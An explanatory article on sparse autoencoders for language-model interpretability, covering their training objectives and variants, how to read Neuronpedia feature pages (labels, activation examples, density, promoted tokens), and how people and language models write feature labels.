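# Reading sparse autoencoder features in language models, and why their labels are uncertain

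## What a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a language model, a larger network that predicts the next piece of a text. The SAE takes the list of numbers that the model produces at one point in its computation and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions, drawn from a stock of thousands or millions. Each direction, called a feature, may correspond to something the model represents, such as a place, a programming language or an apologetic tone. People or other language models then give each feature a short label based on the text on which it is active.

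The label is written last, and the SAE's training does not use it. Judging how far to trust a label requires knowing what the SAE did before anyone wrote it, which is mostly fairly simple linear algebra.

### Activation vectors and the residual stream

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, before a language model processes it. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a standard test case, has 12 layers and uses lists of 768 numbers.

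Each layer reads a token's running list of numbers, computes something from it and adds the result back in. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running list, called the residual stream, as a shared channel. At any depth, it equals the token's original list plus the outputs of all the layers so far. Some of those outputs carry information from earlier tokens, so the list at the word "bank" can reflect a river mentioned a sentence before. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next token. An activation vector consists of the numbers for one token at one layer, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 768 dimensions.

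There is little reason to expect that the 768 numbers in the residual stream can be interpreted one by one. As Elhage and colleagues point out, the axes are arbitrary, since one could rotate the whole space, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model with exactly the same behaviour but different numbers. Neurons, the individual units inside a layer, looked more promising because the model applies a nonlinear function to each of them separately, so their axes are not arbitrary. But individual neurons often turned out to respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) mentions one in an image model that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

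### Superposition

The usual explanation for the mixing is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If each concept has its own direction and the directions overlap slightly, the presence of one concept looks like a faint presence of several others. This interference does little harm when each concept is rare, because two rare concepts seldom appear together.

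In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this happening in tiny networks with artificial data. They trained a network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in overlapping directions. They write that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

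Crowding is also not the only route to a mixed neuron. Bricken and colleagues give a neat counterexample with a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which calls for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one feature only, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of them, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even with no superposition at all. (Some researchers now dispute that real neurons are as mixed as all this supposes.)

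Still, the hypothesis suggested a remedy, which was to look for directions instead of neurons. Word vectors offered some precedent, since the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, then finding that set is a known mathematical problem called sparse dictionary learning, which researchers had applied to images in the 1990s. Two groups applied a simple version to language models in the autumn of 2023. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. A month later, Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published their work on a model with one layer and 512 neurons.

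### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Write $x$ for an activation vector. The SAE's first half, the encoder, computes one number per feature:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each feature. The SAE computes the activation of feature $i$ by multiplying each entry of row $i$ by the matching entry of $x$, summing the products, and adding the feature's constant from $b_{\text{enc}}$. ReLU then replaces the result with zero if it is negative. In a well-trained SAE, nearly all the entries of $z$ are zero for any given token.

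The second half, the decoder, tries to get $x$ back:

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here each feature has a column, its feature direction $d_i$. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is a fixed offset plus each active feature's direction, multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts all these weights, over hundreds of millions of tokens or more, to make the following loss small on average:

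$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up the feature activations, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its weight. The language model stays frozen while the autoencoder trains.

A feature is therefore two objects that share an index. Its encoder row and constant determine when it is active and how strongly, and its decoder column determines what it contributes when active. The encoder row and decoder column can point in different directions. Cunningham and colleagues forced them to be the same vector, partly to remove doubt about which was "the" direction, but most later SAEs let them differ. This matters when reading a label, because the passages on which a feature is active are evidence about its encoder, while the effect of adding its direction to the model depends on its decoder.

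### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activation vectors have only two entries, the offset is zero, and the dictionary holds three directions of length 1: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE has to rebuild the vector (1.2, 1.6).

The third direction at strength 2 does this exactly, since 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). So do the first two together, at strengths 1.2 and 1.6. Both solutions have zero error, so only the penalty separates them. It is 2λ for the first solution and 2.8λ for the second, and training prefers the third direction. (Geometrically, the single direction is the hypotenuse of a right triangle and the pair of directions are its legs.)

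Training would settle slightly short of the "exact" rebuild. With the third direction at strength $s$, the loss is $(2-s)^2 + \lambda s$, which is smallest at $s = 2 - \lambda/2$. If λ is 0.2, the feature's activation is 1.9 instead of 2. This effect is called shrinkage. The penalty grows with the size of an activation as well as with the number of active features, so it pulls every activation somewhat below the value that would give the best reconstruction.

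Training could also lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths. If the third direction were (6, 8), ten times as long, a strength of 0.2 would give the same reconstruction with a tenth of the penalty. To prevent this, researchers fix the decoder columns at length 1, or multiply each activation by the length of its column before adding up the penalty.

The encoder's task is harder. If its rows were copies of the three directions, with no constants, the vector (1.2, 1.6) would produce activations of 1.2, 1.6 and 2. All three are positive, so the decoder would produce (2.4, 3.2), twice the original vector. The first feature should be inactive here, so its row has to be something like (1, −0.75), which gives 0 on (1.2, 1.6) but still gives 1 on (1, 0). This is one reason encoder rows come to differ from decoder columns. In general, finding the sparsest set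 of strengths for a given vector is a hard search problem, and an encoder can only approximate the answer with one multiplication and one cutoff. Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as an advantage, because a stronger method might find features that the language model itself cannot access.

### TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU

Most of the later designs change how the SAE keeps $z$ sparse and leave the rest alone.

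Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI brought TopK to language models in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token and sets the others to zero. This fixes the number of active features, so the penalty term is no longer needed and the shrinkage it caused disappears. In the example above, the third direction is the only exact solution when $k = 1$. When $k = 2$, both solutions give the same loss.

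A fixed $k$ allows every token the same number of active features, even though some tokens carry more information than others. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead apply the limit to a whole batch, so the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest activations across $n$ tokens. In their tests, some tokens had a single active feature and others had more than 80. After training, they replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold so that a token's features don't depend on the rest of the batch.

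JumpReLU gives every feature its own learned threshold. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) motivates this by noting that an encoder's score for a feature is often slightly above zero even when the feature is absent. An ordinary ReLU lets those false positives through. Lowering the constant removes them but also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. A threshold sets the scores below it to zero without changing those above it. The penalty in this design counts active features regardless of their size, so in the example the third direction still has the lower penalty, λ against 2λ.

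For someone reading features, the choice of design mostly affects which weak activations are kept. Under plain TopK, a feature can be off on a token merely because other features were stronger there. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as a reason to switch to a threshold after training. The choice of design has less effect on how readable the features are. Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared randomly chosen features from JumpReLU, TopK and one other design, both manually and with automated methods, and found them similarly interpretable.

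### From small models to large ones

The 2023 papers left open whether the method would work on models that people use. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) released a public set of SAEs, each trained in about three hours. In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized commercial model. Gao and colleagues followed within weeks with one for GPT-4. Large open collections came next, including Llama Scope and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's Gemma 3 models.

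| SAEs | Language model | Where the SAE reads | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | one-layer research model | its 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 |
| Bloom | GPT-2 small | residual stream, every layer | 24,576 |
| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet | residual stream, middle layer | about 1, 4 and 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | GPT-4 | residual stream, five sixths of the way up | up to 16 million |
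| He and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | four places in every layer | about 32,000 and 128,000 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3, five sizes | several places in every layer | about 16,000 to 1 million |

Bloom's set is a useful example because it is small. The residual stream has 768 dimensions, and the dictionary for each layer has 32 times as many features, or 24,576. An average of 12 to 71 features are active per token, depending on the layer.

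### What the builder decides

Whoever trains an SAE makes at least four choices that shape which features exist to be labelled.

The features an autoencoder extracts depend partly on which layer of the model it is trained on. In Bloom's examples, a layer 2 feature fires on the fragment "c" when the software has split it from the start of a word, while a layer 10 feature seems to concern violence and conflict. Templeton and colleagues chose the middle of the model because they expected to find abstract features there. Gao and colleagues chose a later layer, but not one so late that the model's activity would be entirely about predicting the next token.

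The features an SAE learns depend on its training text, because the loss is an average over that text. A pattern that never occurs in the text contributes nothing to the loss, so no feature will form for it, and a very rare pattern contributes very little. Bloom used 300 million tokens of web pages, and Neuronpedia's *0-RES-JB*, the configuration page for the first of these SAEs, gives a context of 128 tokens. A pattern that only becomes apparent over several pages of a novel is very unlikely to get a feature from such short passages. For the chat versions of Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs further on real user prompts with the models' own replies.

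A wider dictionary, meaning one with more features, can make finer distinctions. In the 1-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a feature for popular tourist attractions, which responds to the Eiffel Tower, the Sistine Chapel and the Golden Gate Bridge. In the 34-million-feature dictionary, they found a feature whose strongest activations are nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge. However, many of the added features can go unused. About 65% of the features in the 34-million-feature dictionary were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the 1-million-feature one. Gao and colleagues kept the share to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features by changing how the autoencoder is initialized and adding a term to the loss that reactivates dead features.

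Researchers also choose the sparsity, which they set through λ or $k$. The right value is unknown, and Bloom says it is unclear how many features one should expect per token. The same λ can also give different sparsity at different layers. Bloom used one λ for every layer, and the average number of active features rose from 12 at the first layer to 71 at the tenth. Part of that rise may be an artefact. Activation vectors get longer in later layers, and the squared error grows with the square of their length while the penalty grows only in proportion to it, so at the same λ the penalty counts for less relative to the error. McDougall and colleagues release SAEs for some layers at targets of 10, 50 and 150 active features, so a user can get three different breakdowns of the same token at the same layer of the same model.

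### What the loss leaves out

Even a good SAE fails to reconstruct part of the activation vectors, and that part has no features to label. Bloom's SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2 small accounts for about 93% of the variance in the vectors. When its reconstructions replace the real vectors, the model's prediction loss rises from 3.3 to 3.45. Gao and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, with the 16-million-feature SAE in place, predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

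The more basic problem is that even the part the SAE does capture need not be meaningful, because the loss has terms only for error and sparsity. In the two-dimensional example, adding the third direction lowered the loss, and it would have done so whether (0.6, 0.8) stood for one concept, two concepts that often occur together, or nothing anyone could name. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case in a footnote. An SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could reconstruct every vector perfectly by having a direction for each, but it would reveal no structure.

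Practical SAEs may be far from that limit, but nobody can check this directly on a real language model, because nobody has a list of its true features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four SAE designs on synthetic data built from known directions. Each data point was a vector of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 directions out of 3,200, some common and some very rare. All four SAEs had the correct dictionary size and sparsity, and all four explained about 71% of the variance, which would normally count as a decent result. TopK recovered 43% of the true directions, while the other three, including BatchTopK and JumpReLU, recovered 7 to 9%, nearly all of them the most common ones. When every direction was equally common, TopK found practically all of them, but BatchTopK found only about 3 of the 3,200 and still had a respectable reconstruction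 score. Random directions packed 32 to a dimension may well be a harsher test than real activations. Still, the result shows that an SAE can have a good reconstruction score and miss almost all of the true directions, and tests on real models with partly random SAEs raise a similar doubt.

Researchers have mostly worded this carefully. Bricken and colleagues take no position on whether a model is composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. McDougall and colleagues call the learned directions "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the model may or may not be using. "Feature" is still the usual term, and it is safest to read it as the name of a numbered unit. Training a sparse autoencoder on one layer of GPT-2 small yields 24,576 such units, each with a row and a column of weights and one or two constants, but no description. The descriptions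 come from a separate step. In its most common form, which *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) summarises, researchers collect the passages on which a unit is active and ask a language model what they have in common.

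## How to read a feature's page in a public browser

Anyone can look up a published feature on Neuronpedia, a free website that gives each feature its own page. The label is at the top and the evidence is below it, so a reader can check the label against the evidence. To do this, the reader needs to know something about how the site computes each item, because several measure less than they seem to.

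### Neuronpedia and its holdings

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 small. Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, recalls that it soon became a role-playing game in which players wrote descriptions of neurons. They submitted more than 10,000, and half of those scored higher than GPT-4's. But the game served only one narrow research question, and in early 2024 Lin closed it and rebuilt the site for researchers, many of whom were by then working on SAE features. Joseph Bloom, who had trained the GPT-2 small SAEs, provided direction for the rebuild. When Lin released the code and data in March 2025, the site covered 11 models, with over 60 million features and similar items and over 50 million labels.

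Neuronpedia has grown a good deal since. Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, count more than 64 million features for the Gemma 3 models alone, including those of transcoders, a related kind of network. The site also hosts Llama Scope, Alibaba's Qwen Scope, SAEs for Gemma 4 and many others. On 9 November 2026 it returned to its original subject, neurons, when its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million community explanations.

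The layout of a feature's page comes from Anthropic. Bricken and colleagues published a browser that shows activating passages and effects on the output for every feature in 90 dictionaries, and Templeton and colleagues made another for Claude 3 Sonnet. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, generates its page data with *SAEDashboard* (Decode Research, 2024), a program originally designed to replicate Anthropic's pages.

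### The address and the source text

The rest of this section often returns to the feature with the address llama3.1-8b, 15-llamascope-res-131k, 26625. The first part names the language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The second names the SAE, one of 256 that He and colleagues trained for Llama Scope. It reads the residual stream after layer 15 (counting from zero, so the sixteenth of 32) and has 131,072 features. The last part is the feature's index in that SAE. Features 26624 and 26626 need not be related to it, and feature 26625 in the smaller SAE for the same layer is a different feature.

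Further down, the page gives the source of the text used to compute its statistics. Here, the text is 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens, from SlimPajama, a public collection made up mostly of web pages. He and colleagues trained the SAE on the same collection. The page can only show when a feature is active within this sample, which would contain about three examples of a feature active on one token in a million. For an SAE on Gemma 3 27B, Neuronpedia used 392,802 passages of 256 tokens each, or about 100 million tokens, which would contain about a hundred examples of such a feature.

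The smaller Llama Scope dictionary for layer 15 has a listed context of 1,024 tokens, but the passages on its feature pages are only 128 tokens long. If a feature depends on something several hundred tokens back, these passages will mostly leave it out.

### The label

Each automatic label has a short credit beside it, listing the labelling method and the explainer, the language model that wrote the label. For feature 26625, the credit is "oai_token-act-pair · gpt-4o-mini". In this method, the explainer receives passages as tokens paired with their activations. The explainer here was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

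Some features have several labels. For a feature in Gemma 2 2B, Neuronpedia lists "references to density in various contexts", "density" and "density of things", each from a different explainer. This agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the explainers probably saw much the same passages, so their labels aren't three independent opinions. Small differences between labels can be more useful. For a feature at layer 15 of Llama 3.1, one label is about "products and product-related terms" and another is about the word "product" or "products". A reader could test which fits better by checking whether "merchandise" activates the feature.

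The labelling method also determines which other parts of the page can be used to check the label. According to Neuronpedia's page for *np_acts-logits-general*, one of the site's own labelling methods, the explainer receives the feature's top ten promoted tokens as well as the text around its strongest activations. If the resulting label matches the promoted tokens, that confirms little, because the explainer was given them. GPT-4o mini received only text tokens and their activations when it labelled feature 26625, so the promoted tokens are separate evidence for checking that label.

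The site may show labels that no person has read. One recent label from that same method consists of hundreds of words of the explainer's reasoning and breaks off at "Let's reconsider". Labels also change. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a blog post from November 2025, announced new labels for many Gemma 2 features, so anyone who quotes a label should record its explainer and the date. According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, users can write labels and vote on them, and some labels have a score of up to 100.

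### Top activating examples

To find examples, the software runs every passage in the sample through the language model and the SAE and records the feature's activation on each token. The page shows the passages with the highest activations and shades each token by how strongly the feature activates on it. Anthropic's browser for Claude 3 Sonnet uses white for no activation and orange for the strongest activation.

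The shading matters as much as the text, because a feature is active on particular tokens and the subject of the passage may be incidental. If ten passages all come from recipes but the shaded token is always the colon after "Ingredients", the feature may respond to colons that open a list, in recipes or anywhere else. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the words after the shaded token can't have caused the activation, but they are still worth reading because the feature may help the model predict them.

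The passages that activate a feature most strongly can give a misleading picture of the rest. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found is also active, more weakly, on similar bridges, other monuments and tourist attractions. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critical response, points out that by Anthropic's own rating, the median passage that activates the feature is "irrelevant" to the bridge.

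Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this. They argue that the largest activations influence the model's behaviour most, and that very weak ones probably mean little. That is a reasonable defence of the name for the strong activations, but it isn't evidence that the name describes everything the feature is active on. A reader who wants a full description needs examples from the whole range of activations. In Anthropic's browser, each feature's number links to a larger random sample.

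### The activation histogram and density

The activation histogram shows how often the feature was active at each strength, leaving out zeros. Readers can use it to judge how typical the example passages are. If the passages peak at 12 and most activations are below 2, the passages represent only a small part of the feature's activity. The histogram doesn't show what the weaker activations have in common.

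Density is the share of tokens on which the feature is active at all. Neuronpedia lists a density of 0.041% for feature 26625. If this was measured on the page's own sample of 3,145,728 tokens, the feature was active on about 1,290 of them, far more than people usually read on a feature page.

Density is also a quick test of whether a label is too broad or too narrow. Feature 12 in the same dictionary has the label "references to specific individuals and their relationships or history", but Neuronpedia gives its density as 0.001%, or one token in 100,000 (about thirty in the whole sample). Web pages mention specific people far more often than that, so the feature must be inactive on nearly all such mentions, and the label is much too broad. By contrast, Neuronpedia records a feature of Gemma 2 2B as active on 2.132% of tokens, about one in 47, so a label naming a single rare subject would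 probably be too narrow for it.

Density depends on the source text, so a feature for Python code will look rarer in a sample of news than in a sample of programming forums. Density also counts a barely positive activation the same as a very strong one.

### Promoted and suppressed tokens

The page has two lists of tokens, under the headings "Positive logits" and "Negative logits". A logit is the score that a language model gives to a possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The model gets these scores by multiplying its final vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The browser applies the same matrix directly to a feature direction:

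$$\ell_i = W_U\,d_i$$

The result has one number per token. The page prints the ten highest as promoted tokens and the ten lowest as suppressed tokens.

Suppose a feature has the direction (0.6, 0.8) from the two-dimensional example, and the rows for "river" and "loan" are (1, 2) and (2, −1). The number for "river" is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2, and the number for "loan" is 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4. With an activation of 2, the feature directly adds 4.4 to the score of "river" and 0.8 to the score of "loan". The difference of 3.6 multiplies the odds of "river" against "loan" by $e^{3.6}$, or about 37.

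Real models also rescale the final vector before this step. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) therefore applies the model's final normalization to the feature direction before multiplying. Differences in scaling are one reason not to compare values between different models' pages.

This calculation is a version of the logit lens, which the post *interpreting GPT* introduced for whole activation vectors. The post calls it a "simple (if partial)" lens. That limitation matters here because the formula goes straight from the feature direction to the output and omits everything that later layers do. In Llama 3.1 8B, sixteen more layers follow layer 15, and any of them can amplify the feature's contribution, cancel it or use it to compute something else. The promoted tokens describe only the part of the feature's effect that reaches the output directly, without passing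 through the computations in those layers.

The list of promoted tokens tends to be more informative in later layers. Liu and Deng measured this without using any text. They counted a feature's promoted tokens as coherent if the top ten had similar spellings and similar embeddings, and if the feature's effect was concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of features that met these criteria was near zero in the early layers, still below 1% around layer 11, and over 50% at the last layer. The exact shares depend on the cut-offs, but the pattern across layers hardly changed when Liu and Deng varied them. An incoherent list at layer 5 is therefore no reason to think that a feature is meaningless.

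When a feature's list of promoted tokens is coherent, it tends to predict a real effect. Liu and Deng removed features with coherent lists, one at a time, from the model's activations on the passage where each was strongest. The score of the feature's top promoted token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the model and layer. Removing comparison features without coherent lists, matched for size and active on the same token, changed the score by 0.02 to 0.13. Other features had large effects on the next layer's attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on other tokens, and a list of promoted tokens can't show those effects.

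The list of promoted tokens also reflects only half of the feature, because it uses only the decoder column. Liu and Deng run a similar calculation on the encoder side, comparing the encoder's weights with the vectors that the model assigns to input tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives clear results for many features in the early layers and for almost none after the first third of the model. In Gemma 2, which uses the same matrix for input and output tokens, the promoted tokens are often coherent in the early layers too, but they may just repeat the word the feature responds to.

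*Query Lens* (2026) combines the two sides and adds indirect effects through later parts of the model. It reports coherent tokens for features that can't be interpreted with the ordinary logit lens. Feature pages on Neuronpedia still show the direct calculation.

Ten tokens are also a tiny part of the vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in Llama 3.1. Some features in GPT-2 small slightly raise or lower the logits of thousands of tokens depending on whether each token begins with a space, and the ten highest can look random. Such a pattern is easier to notice in a histogram of all the values. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) makes the general point that this type of reading reflects the unembedding matrix as well as the vector. The dense Gemma feature above promotes "and", "to", "for", "has" and "in", which is weak evidence of what the feature represents.

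### Nearest features, test box and steering

The page also lists the features with the most similar directions. Cosine similarity is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the lengths of the two vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. For (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1) it is 0.8, which is unremarkable in two dimensions. But the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 entries, and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a similarity of about 1/64, or 0.016, positive or negative. Even a similarity of 0.3 is far larger than would be expected by chance.

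Close neighbours help a reader see what a label leaves out. If a feature labelled "density" had a near neighbour for population density and another for the density of liquids, the first label would probably need narrowing. Neighbours have similar directions, so they contribute similarly to the reconstruction, but they are not necessarily active on the same text, because activation depends on the encoder.

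The test box is the most direct way to challenge a label. The reader types in some text, and the site runs the model and the SAE on it and shows the feature's activation on each token. The reader can then change a single word, translate the sentence, or keep the topic but remove the phrase that seems to activate the feature. A few such tests can refute a label if they turn up text that fits the label but doesn't activate the feature, or text that doesn't fit the label but activates the feature strongly. They can't establish how often the label is right, because the reader made up the sentences, probably with a hypothesis in mind.

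If the page offers steering, the reader can also add the feature direction to the model's activations and see how the output changes. This tests what the feature does, including its effects through later layers, but doesn't show what activates it.

### Feature 26625

The label of feature 26625 is "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities", but nothing in its list of most promoted tokens concerns user interfaces. The top three are "typical", "example" and "ä¾ĭ". The third is 例, the Chinese character for "example", which looks garbled because the page prints a stand-in character for each byte of some non-English tokens. The rest of the list has "sample", two more forms of "example", "Typical", the Turkish "örnek" (example), the character 示 (show) and a Korean word for "appearance".

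The values are small, 0.10 at most. Other features from the same layer give some idea of what this means.

| Feature | Dictionary size | Label | Density | Promoted tokens | Highest value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26625 | 131,072 | technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities | 0.041% | typical, example, 例, sample | 0.10 |
| 12 | 131,072 | references to specific individuals and their relationships or history | 0.001% | FY, fil, Haz, 200 | 0.07 |
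| 26566 | 131,072 | none | 0.000% | mazon, Cyrus, contri, iggers | 0.07 |
| 24987 | 32,768 | geographical locations and addresses | 0.273% | forms of the letter T | 0.24 |

Neuronpedia records no activations for feature 26566, yet the values for its promoted tokens reach 0.07, so a value of that size does not indicate a meaningful effect. Most of the values listed for feature 26625 are 0.07 or 0.08. By contrast, a feature from another collection promotes "Dashboard", "dashboard" and "dashboards", with values up to 2.17. The scales differ between models, but that list is much easier to trust.

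Nine of the ten tokens in feature 26625's list have to do with examples, samples or showing something, across three languages. Words with similar meanings tend to have similar rows in the unembedding matrix, so a direction that promotes one will often promote the others, and the nine tokens aren't nine separate pieces of evidence. Still, the inactive feature's list has no such cluster, and chance seems an unlikely explanation for this one.

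The label may be wrong. The feature may respond to the introduction of examples in general, and its strongest passages may happen to come from software documentation, which is full of them. The explainer would then have described the topic of the passages instead of what the feature responds to. Or the label may be roughly right about when the feature is active, while the promoted tokens show what comes next. Patents and manuals are full of phrases like "Figure 3 shows an example window", and a feature active on "an" in such phrases would fit both the label and the promoted tokens. The feature may instead act mainly through the later layers, in which case its small direct effect would matter little.

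Feature 24987, from the smaller dictionary, shows the risk of settling too quickly on the first explanation. Neuronpedia labels it as being about places and addresses, but it promotes various forms of T and t, including the Cyrillic and Greek letters. It too may be active on one thing and promote another.

The label, density and promoted tokens of feature 26625 give reason to doubt the label, but they don't settle whether it is right. The best evidence would be the passages that activate the feature, especially the tokens with the strongest shading. A few test sentences would also help. "Click the gear icon to open the settings menu" describes an interface without introducing an example, while "Many birds migrate at night, for example" gives an example without mentioning an interface. If only the first activates the feature, the label gains support, but if only the second does, the label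 is probably wrong. If neither does, but "Figure 3 shows an" activates it in the middle of a software patent, the label has the right topic but leaves out the part that matters. The page for feature 12 in the same dictionary lacks the test and steering controls that the page for feature 24987 has, so a reader may need to download the SAE and run these sentences on their own computer.

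## How people and language models write the label

To label a feature by hand, a person reads the passages, proposes a pattern, tests it on new sentences, as with feature 26625, and revises it. Language models now write nearly all published labels, and most of the methods in use stop after the model proposes a pattern.

### Labelling by hand

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses an example to show how labels go wrong. A feature is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a person who doesn't know this opens the feature's page. The shaded token is "stop" in every passage, so the obvious first label is "the word 'stop'". A test on new text quickly shows that this label is wrong, because the feature is inactive on "the bus will stop here". The person rereads the passages, notices "don't" before most of the shaded tokens, and narrows the label to "'stop'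 after 'don't'".

The label "don't stop" is still too narrow, but the mistake is harder to catch because every sentence containing that phrase activates the feature. Finding the mistake requires a sentence that doesn't fit the label but still activates the feature, such as "she won't stop talking". A careful reader therefore tests text that fits the label, to see if it is too broad, and text that doesn't, to see if it is too narrow. Whether the new label should cover negation in general or only "don't" and "won't" depends on whether the feature also activates on "can't stop" and "never stop", and there is always another variant to test.

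EleutherAI used a test that needs no judgement to find features that respond to a word regardless of context. They put the word among 19 random tokens and checked whether the feature was still active. In the early layers of GPT-2, a substantial share of features stayed active, and a label for one of these can simply name the word. The "stop" feature would fail this test, so the reader would know to look at the neighbouring words.

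### The move to language models

At five minutes per feature, one person would need about a year of full-time work to label the 24,576 features of a single GPT-2 small SAE. The 34 million features in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 1,400 years.

Volunteers can't close a gap of that size, although the players of Neuronpedia's game did about as well as GPT-4. Lin hoped to use their labels to fine-tune models that would write better ones. (The game had leaderboards and a language model did the scoring, so some players may have learned which wordings score well.)

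GPT-4 was the first explainer used on a large scale. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had it label neurons from their activations, and OpenAI released the results for every neuron in GPT-2. In a summary that AI Singapore later reposted, OpenAI acknowledged that the vast majority of the labels scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones. The "stop" problem had already appeared in this work. According to the paper's contribution notes, Leo Gao discovered a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the labels were too broad.

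Later comparisons are more favorable to language models. EleutherAI found in 2024 that models and people write similar labels for SAE features, and Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) report the same for Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. But there is little human data. In EleutherAI's test, one researcher labelled 35 features, while the models labelled 350. The comparison also relies on automatic scores, and EleutherAI notes that people don't always write labels with those scores in mind.

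By July 2024, cost was no longer much of an obstacle to labelling features with language models. That month, EleutherAI estimated that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features with its pipeline would cost 1,300 dollars using Llama 3.1, or less than a tenth of a cent per feature, and 8,500 dollars using Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about 200,000 dollars. Most of the saving came from scoring, where the older method used about 24,000 prompt tokens for every five test passages and EleutherAI's used fewer than 800.

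### From examples to a stored phrase

Paulo and colleagues released a pipeline called delphi, which is a good example of the automated step because its prompt is public.

1. Run a large sample of text through the language model and the SAE, and record where each feature is active. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens.
2. For each feature, choose 40 passages of 32 tokens from across the range of its activations.
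3. Put double angle brackets around the active tokens in each passage, and list their activations after it.
4. Send the passages to the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, with fixed instructions and a few solved examples.
5. Take the text that follows a set tag on the last line of the reply, and store it as the label.

One of the solved examples has three passages, with the tokens "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" marked. The sample answer is "Common idioms in text conveying positive sentiment". The passages give decent support for "common idioms", but the only evidence for "positive sentiment" is that all three sentences are cheerful. A person labelling by hand would want to test a gloomy idiom such as "kicked the bucket" before keeping that part. The pipeline stores the label without this test, although a separate scoring step may expose a mistake later.

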